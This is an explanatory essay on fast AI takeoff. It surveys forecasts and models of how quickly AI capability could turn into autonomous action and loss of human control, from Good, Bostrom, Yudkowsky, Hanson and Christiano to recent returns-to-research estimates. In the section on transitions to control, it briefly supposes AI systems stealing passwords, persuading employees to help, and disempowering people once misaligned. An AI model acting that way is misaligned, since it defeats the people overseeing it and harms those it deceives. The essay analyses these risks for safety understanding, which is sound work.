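# Fast AI takeoff: how quickly capability becomes autonomous action and control

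## What is a fast takeoff, and what lies between capability and control?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. People who expect a fast takeoff think it could last months, or perhaps a year, whereas electricity and the computer took decades to spread through the economy. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published its best-known treatment in 2014. The question has since become practical because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors.

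Much of the interest in takeoff speed comes from a worry about control, meaning people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a language model past its safety training. When someone finds a jailbreak today, the developer can patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

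Several steps lie between a model being able to do something and people being unable to stop it. Much confusion comes from treating a measurement of one step as if it covered them all.

### When, and how long

A timeline gives the date when AI will reach some level, while takeoff speed is a duration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) collected some recent warnings that show how easily the two are confused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" (rapidly accelerating progress, with AI doing the research that improves AI) now seems likely to happen in 2027. That gives a date for the explosion but not its length. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. This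 is closer to a duration, but it also implies a date because the year starts now. The magazine adds that even among people with these fears, the common view is that the extreme risks are a few years away.

One can hold that human-level AI is thirty years off and that the passage beyond it will take a week, or that it arrives next year and the passage takes twenty. In practice the two beliefs tend to travel together, and Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, shows why. Tom Davidson did this work for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. He called the latter AGI, artificial general intelligence. His probabilities assume that AGI comes by 2100:

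| Takeoff shorter than | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | From 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | Economy, if AGI needs far less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

Davidson warned that these numbers were "not robust", and they are over three years old. The differences between the columns are more informative than any single entry. Measuring from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do 100% makes takeoff look slower, because he expects AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work, it is already doing more than a fifth of AI research, which speeds up its own progress. The last column changes only how hard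 AGI is to build. Davidson's central guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, while this column uses 10^31, a hundred thousand times fewer. People who think human-level AI is easy to build, and therefore near, also have a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

Davidson's interval ends at human level, which is about where takeoff in the usual sense begins. His best guess for the next stretch, from AGI to systems that far surpass people at nearly everything, was less than a year unless people choose to go slower. So a "three-year takeoff" in his sense and a "one-year takeoff" in someone else's may not conflict.

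### What counts as fast

Writers disagree about what counts as "fast" or "slow", just as they disagree about the endpoints. CeSIA defines a fast takeoff as one that takes days or even hours, and a slow one as one that takes months or years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used three categories: fast for minutes to days, moderate for months or years, and slow for decades or centuries. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore slow by CeSIA's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and most people debating takeoff in 2026 would call it fast.

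Other writers measure takeoff by economic growth rather than growth in ability. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, defines takeoff speed as how fast the world economy grows once human-level AI has matured. By its account, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher associated with "slow takeoff", expects the economy to double in about a year, with later doublings taking less time. The economist Robin Hanson rejects an intelligence explosion but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. Only the sceptic in the comparison expects doublings to take years or longer. Slow takeoff is faster than most people would assume from the name, and CeSIA reports that Christiano likened it to an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

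Speed also differs from continuity. A takeoff is continuous if progress follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it jumps. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Even with no jumps, Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% for a takeoff of under a year and about 60% for one of under five years.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

So far, this section has timed takeoff mostly by what AI could do. Davidson distinguishes this capability takeoff from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects in some part of the world. His 20% threshold, for example, refers to AI that could readily automate a fifth of the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

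He expected capability and impact to advance at different speeds, with the faster one depending on whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. With aligned AI, he guessed that capability would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, but actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%. Use would lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to a system with a good record. He was not confident of this, because a company might keep its best models in-house for AI research and then release far better ones all at once, making the impact sudden.

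He expected the reverse order with misaligned AI. Human decisions about deployment limit the systems' impact only while the systems comply with them. Once the systems could disempower people and tried to, their impact would jump, even with little or no further gain in capability.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when measurable social change begins. This distinction resolves some disputes, since a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The history of electricity suggests that the gaps between stages can be long, as productivity in American manufacturing lagged adoption by two to four decades. But software spreads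 through existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

### Two yardsticks of capability

Most claims about the pace of capability now rest on one of two measures. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced one of them, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on each task, runs an AI agent (a model with tools, working step by step) on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete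 Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that current models succeeded almost always on tasks that take a person under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours, which put their horizon between those two lengths.

The name misleads people. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tried GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A series of a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

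METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20, 2026. Its older set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate. They also apply only to tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

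A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. The best known is the ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Its points have no everyday meaning, so people mostly watch how fast scores rise. A November 2026 report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. An index covers a wider range of tasks than a time horizon does, but its points can't be converted into hours of work.

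### Four transitions

Both measures cover only test performance. Four things have to happen before an ability leads to a loss of control, and each has its own delay.

A model has to succeed at the task under test conditions. The delay here is research time, which depends on algorithms, data and chips.

An AI agent has to do the task reliably with nobody checking. Small error rates add up over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it finishes a 20-step job about 67% of the time and a 200-step job less than 2% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, and getting better at that is one way to shorten the delay between being able to do a task and doing it reliably without supervision.

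Even a very capable AI system can change very little without access to accounts, passwords, money or permission to run commands. People usually grant this access, and purchasing, law, habit and caution slow them down. But a system could avoid these delays by stealing a password or talking an employee into helping.

Finally, people have to be unable to reverse its actions. They retain control as long as they can fix problems by cancelling a password, restoring a backup or switching off a server. A single action can be irreversible before people lose control more broadly. For example, nobody can recall a leaked document. Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain power over events and people can no longer take it back.

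Progress along these lines can be uneven, as AI that writes software shows. In tests, it handles jobs of about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam, a critic of the fast forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap between tests and real work is widening.

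Access has grown faster than reliability. OpenAI's researchers began using agents before they were dependable, and iXBT reports that more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once by mid-October. Reversibility has changed least. Programmers can restore old versions of their code when a change goes wrong, but that does not help if an agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes a secret key.

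### Adding up the delays

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous AI ability takes 4 months to go from failing tests to passing them, 14 more to become reliable, 6 more for the system to gain access, and another 24 before people can no longer undo what it does. If these steps happen one after another, they take 48 months. If AI research ran four times as fast and shortened only the first step, from four months to one, the total would fall only to 45 months, because the other three steps would still take 44.

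The steps can overlap, however. If companies connect their systems to email, code and bank accounts while the models are still unreliable, as software firms do, the six months for access pass during the fourteen for reliability, and the total falls from 48 months to 42. The delays also depend on one another. Davidson suggests that a superhuman system might quickly get past barriers to its own deployment, for instance by persuading regulators in good faith. In that case, a gain in capability would also shorten the wait for access.

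The average firm may take decades to reorganise itself around AI, but that need not delay a loss of control, because access in a few important places could be enough. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that some AI system could disempower humanity before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He did not go higher because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them before it could overpower anyone.

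## Why did early writers expect a sudden jump, and what was the reply?

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the best-known early argument for a sudden jump. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

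If we accept Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, then such a machine could presumably design a better one. But it might be only slightly better. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% more capable, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, yet the total gain never gets much past 20%. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who later stated the missing premise that an increase in a system's intelligence has to produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That is an empirical claim, and Good gave no evidence for it.

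Good's argument also starts from a machine already far beyond people, so it needs a further step to get there from human level, which Good supplied with guesses about cost. Good (1962) thought that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, they could build a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more money. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In 1965 he supposed that an ultraintelligent machine might cost about twice as much as a human-level one. Language models have given these guesses little support so far, because each big step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took many times more computation than the one before.

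Good predicted what the machine would be made of better than when it would arrive. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He said the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out.

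### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom tried to separate the things that would decide how fast an explosion goes. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, defines optimization power as the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort at the same recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement.

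Bostrom expected the effort put into improving an AI system to grow in two stages. First, people would put more money and work into a promising project. Later, the system would do most of the work of improving itself, so every gain in its intelligence would add to the effort behind the next gain. He thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low at about the same time. A system that had just reached human level might read fast enough to learn a great deal from the internet. If it ran on little hardware, its owners could improve it by buying much more. Or the last missing insight might arrive when everything else was already in place, and the whole system would start working at once.

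Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the formula into equations. Let *I* be the system's intelligence and let the effort be α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, growth settles down to a fixed amount per year and there is no explosion.

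It's easiest to see the difference by leaving out the outside researchers and supposing that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year:

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | The first four doublings take |
|---|---|
| doubles | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| stays the same | 1 year each |
| halves | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in theory intelligence becomes infinite after two years, though real systems would hit some limit first.

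The speed of takeoff therefore depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes as systems improve, which the formula doesn't specify. As Benthall notes, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. If progress speeds up, one can always say afterwards that effort rose or that recalcitrance fell. The formula is best used to organise the question, and the claims about effort and recalcitrance need evidence.

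Those claims met objections early. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. A similar objection applied to hardware, since the project would already have bought more chips if they were cheap and helped. This objection has held up well. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public web long before the models could do skilled work, and they bought enormous numbers of chips. One reserve may remain, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls a hardware overhang. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as it is ready.

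Participants also found the argument about rising effort incomplete. Many projects attract more money and people without contributing as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does. Bostrom did not estimate how much the effort would have to grow, or when the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

Benthall went further and argued that an AI cannot get much better at prediction by changing itself. It can make its calculations more accurate, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior (what it assumes before seeing any data) without data. To improve further, it has to collect more data, which requires contact with the outside world. I think this argument proves less than Benthall wanted.

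A limit slows an AI only when the AI gets near it, and the argument doesn't show that these limits are near human ability. Still, data and hardware have mattered as much to language models as he would have expected.

### Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, agreed that the open question was how much an AI would gain by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

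Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces. An AI might rewrite its own code or rent more computers within days, whereas a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky expected an AI to make most of its gains through code and rented computers.

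His main evidence that the returns would be large came from human evolution. If each improvement in the brain had been much harder to find than the last, the later ones should have taken evolution far longer. But he saw no sign that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took ten times as long as the step before it. To him, brain size seemed to have grown at a steady or somewhat accelerating rate. He added that other species should have nearly caught up with humans if returns had fallen steeply, and that human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains.

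Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement with the evolution of hominid brains. Natural selection acted on those brains from outside, with roughly steady pressure, while an AI that improves itself would apply more pressure as it got smarter. If steady pressure produced steady gains, he argued, growing pressure on the same problem should produce accelerating gains. He also saw plenty of room above human level, given how badly people do at tasks like multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads.

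The fossil evidence is weaker than the argument needs. Yudkowsky conceded that it is hard to quantify, since brain size is a poor measure of what a brain can do. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened as hominids came to compete more with their brains, in which case the later gains took more selection pressure than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky replied that evolution can only build complex machinery one step at a time, with each step depending on earlier ones, so extra pressure would have helped less than one might think. Some of the difference in ability between people and chimpanzees may also come from a one-time gain, the ability to pass on knowledge, which an AI trained on human writing already has.

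Human science is a more awkward comparison for Yudkowsky, whose own impression was that the number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century while real progress stayed roughly constant. If that happened because the remaining problems were harder, AI researchers will run into the same difficulty. He mostly blamed bureaucracy and the trouble people have working in large groups, which need not hold back one AI running on more hardware, but he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. Why progress did not speed up is the most important disagreement in his paper, and researchers now try to settle it with modern quantitative growth models.

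Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. Today's systems don't test this cleanly, because people still work alongside them. When OpenAI's agents finish about half of the company's short research tasks, its engineers can do much of the rest. A partly automated laboratory can keep speeding up for years even if none of its models can improve itself alone, and Yudkowsky's two outcomes leave that period out.

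He also used protein structure prediction as a landmark that an AI would reach late in its rise. In his example, the AI would then order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular machinery. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods. This advance came earlier than in his example and did not lead to an AI building molecular machinery. That counts against his example more than against the feedback loop, since he allowed that an AI might find another route.

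### Hanson's reply

Hanson mainly questioned how one project could get so far ahead. In his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work.

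Hanson pointed out that tools already improve one another throughout the economy, and that the firms that make them buy from and copy each other. Sometimes a group of tools improves unusually fast, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out. He counted at most three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy. A company in a basement would need a burst stronger than nearly all the others, and would have to sustain it without the rest of the world's help.

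Hanson's own forecast of very fast growth came from a model in which people copy human minds into computers and run as many copies as they can afford. Yudkowsky objected that more minds of the same kind matter less than faster, larger or better-designed ones. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work. Hanson answered that leaving such effects out of a model did not mean he thought they were negligible.

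They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from past changes in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who reasons this way picks different past cases. Ray Kurzweil picked the steady improvement of computer chips, while another commentator picked failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky also thought a forecast as exact as a doubling time of a month to a year was overconfident. But he preferred to reason from the causes of growth, and that method leaves people just as free to choose their assumptions.

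Language models have supported part of Hanson's view and part of Yudkowsky's. Several companies sell models of similar ability, they hire from one another, and the work takes huge data centres. That looks more like the economy Hanson described than a secret breakthrough at a small project. Yudkowsky had suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match human civilisation's effort on the relevant problems, but that now looks doubtful. His view fits better with the fact that one general model can translate, write code and answer legal questions, instead of a separate program doing each. None of this shows that the leading company's lead will stay small once AI does most of the research. If its models speed up its own work and it stops selling the best ones, a lead of a few months could grow, perhaps into what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

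### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano expected an intelligence explosion but not a sudden jump. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that this earlier AI will already be useful and widely used. In reply to the argument from evolution, he said that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their poor performance is weak evidence about how steadily ability rises when engineers aim for it throughout.

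A jump could still happen if the last component mattered far more than the others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of copying a human brain into a computer, where 99% of the work might yield far less than 99% of the ability. The fewer breakthroughs remain, the more each one could add. Language models have mostly developed as Christiano expected, with companies finding uses for many weaker versions along the way, but a future method might develop differently.

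In 2018 he gave a test to tell the views apart. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If the economy went straight from its present pace to doubling in a year, the takeoff would be fast by this test.

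Even a slow takeoff could be quick. If the economy doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the first three doublings would take seven years and all the later ones together would take only one more. The advantage of a slow takeoff is that people would see the effects of weaker systems first, perhaps including smaller failures that resemble the dangerous ones.

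Christiano later proposed watching AI revenue, because world output can't settle the dispute until very late. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they might earn anything from $10 million, about what a team of ten could earn, to $10 trillion. If someone who holds the fast view spreads their probability evenly over those six factors of ten, each tenfold rise in revenue without explosive growth rules out a sixth of the original range. Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023. Reaching that level without explosive growth would rule out a third of the range and shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds would be ruled out and the factor would be three.

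A critic who expected a fast takeoff replied that Christiano had made up this prediction for him. He thought language models were not early versions of the system that would take off, so he considered their revenue irrelevant to takeoff. He added that everyone should have expected at least $1 billion, since translation alone was said to be a $60 billion industry. Christiano answered that the critic still had to accept that takeoff is slow if weaker AI transforms the world first, whatever comes afterwards.

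Both had a point, and the size of the update depends on where the range starts. Someone who had always expected at least $1 billion would spread their probability over four factors of ten instead of six. At $100 billion, half of that probability would be ruled out, and the odds would shift by a factor of two rather than three. Someone who expected ordinary AI to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would not have to update yet, though Christiano asked why it should stop there. Even a large update would concern only the years before explosive growth, which Christiano also expected. We would learn little from it about how fast things go once that growth begins.

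## How do current models calculate the speed of takeoff, and what could break the loop?

Good assumed that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep an explosion going. Recent models quantify this with the returns to research, a measure from the economics of innovation that is usually called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computer chips, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. When AI systems do the research themselves, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

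Most of these models hold the supply of chips fixed, since new chip factories would come too late to drive a very fast takeoff. Researchers call an explosion that comes from better software alone a "software intelligence explosion."

### The basic loop

Let *S* be the level of software and *R* the total research done so far. The definition of r gives

*S* = *R*^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*:

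d*R*/d*t* = *cS*

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, because *S* has doubled. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, the loop runs like this:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
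|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 11 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.6 years | 160 months |

At r = 1.5, software would in theory become infinitely good after about 15 months, much as intelligence does in the fastest version of Bostrom's formula.

The rows differ greatly after ten doublings but much less after three. Three doublings, an eightfold gain, take about seven months at r = 1.5 and a little over twelve at r = 0.7. A loop that is going to slow down can therefore still produce a remarkable first year, and people living through that year would find it hard to tell which row matched their situation.

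The equations simplify by assuming that AI can do every research task, that experiments never have to wait for chips, that new models need no time to train, and that software can improve forever. They also treat a thousand researchers working for a day as equal to one working for a thousand days. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, corrects this last assumption with a number *p*, which is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Each doubling then takes 2^(*p*(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With *p* = 0.5 and r = 1.5, ten doublings take 19 months instead of 13. Duplication makes the acceleration more gradual, but progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1.

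### What is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that the efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance grew about 2.51-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.36-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by that of the second gives an r of 1.07. If staff had grown 2.6-fold, r would be just below 1.

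Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, also collected earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill. The last column below puts each central value into the basic loop, again with a first doubling of three months:

| Source | What it measures | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 10 months |
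| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 17 months |
| Forethought | mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 19 months |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 25 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 62 months |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 | 7 to 30 months |

Most of the central values are above 1, and so is the whole range for language models, the most relevant field here. This is evidence for acceleration, but it is weaker than the same number of independent estimates would be, because a few people wrote most of these papers and some of the estimates share data. Most of the ranges also extend below 1.

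A deeper problem is that all of this software progress happened while developers were buying far more chips every year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in big training runs but little in small ones. If software progress depended on growing scale, the historical r is too high for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing.

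Tadepalli cites an attempt to separate efficiency gains that depend on scale from those that don't. It accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and attributes 2,700-fold of that to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's ratio would give an r of about 0.1, and the feedback loop would be very weak. This estimate is probably too low, because a developer that stopped buying chips would still have today's enormous stock, and new ideas that work well at that scale would still be worth finding. But it shows that r can vary greatly depending on which efficiency gains are counted.

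Other problems make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat better AI as more researchers of the same ability. If, as Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees suggests, one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, this understates what smarter AI would add.

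### From full automation onwards

An estimate of r shows how the pace of progress would change, but not how fast it would be at the start. Forethought's starting point is AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but progress would speed up by much less because experiments still need chips. Five AI researchers in one survey guessed that overall progress would be two to twenty times as fast, with a geometric mean of five. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14, which suggests that such guesses are very uncertain.

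Forethought estimated a speed-up in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It combined this with the range for r in the table and a guess about how far software can improve, then ran the model many times with randomly drawn values. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of the runs, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20% of the runs, and within four months in about 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with both chips and software improving. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, so software alone has to make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress.

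Most of the 60% comes from the initial jump. If r were 1, an eightfold speed-up would deliver eight years of software progress in a year, which counts as four years of overall progress, without any explosion. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one would require a very large jump or sustained acceleration. The three-year result is therefore more robust than the ten-year result, but it depends on researchers' guesses about a workforce that none of them has worked with.

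Chan and colleagues use a similar equation and get a more striking result. They calculate that if AI did all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's.

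The calculation uses λ, which describes how much progress rises when more researchers work at the same time, and β, which describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called r. Averaging three estimates by Ho and Whitfill gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Nine doublings then take 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

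This assumes that AI can do all the research from the first day, that neither chips nor data run short, and that r does not fall. The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, as if they never got in one another's way. Tadepalli caps λ at 1, as does Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If β is kept the same instead, r drops to 0.99 and progress never speeds up. Changing λ without β is a little unfair, because both come from the same fit to the data, but the headline result clearly depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

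The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden growth of the workforce when AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute as current ones. Forethought's eightfold jump represents the effect of this larger workforce.

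### Adding up milestones

In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI takes over its own development and soon becomes superhuman. To work out the pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guessed how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips, and then how many times faster the work would go with AI's help. They assumed that a superhuman coder, able to do any programming job in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human programmer, would arrive in March 2027.

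| Stage | Time needed by people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Stage ends (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

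Roughly 118 years of human research thus fit into 13 months. The smallest speed-up is only fivefold because programming is just one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast, but that people would still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run next.

The later speed-ups matter more. If AI made research 25 times as fast and then got no better at it, the last two stages would take about four and a half years instead of nine months. There is little evidence for a speed-up figure like 2,000, since nothing resembling those systems exists. The estimates of human effort are just as uncertain, with an 80% range for the last stage of 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence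 to extrapolate from.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, replaced it that month. It covers three stages, in which AI takes over programming, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The project considers it the most likely cause of an intelligence explosion, because chips limit how many experiments anyone can run, but better choices get more out of each one.

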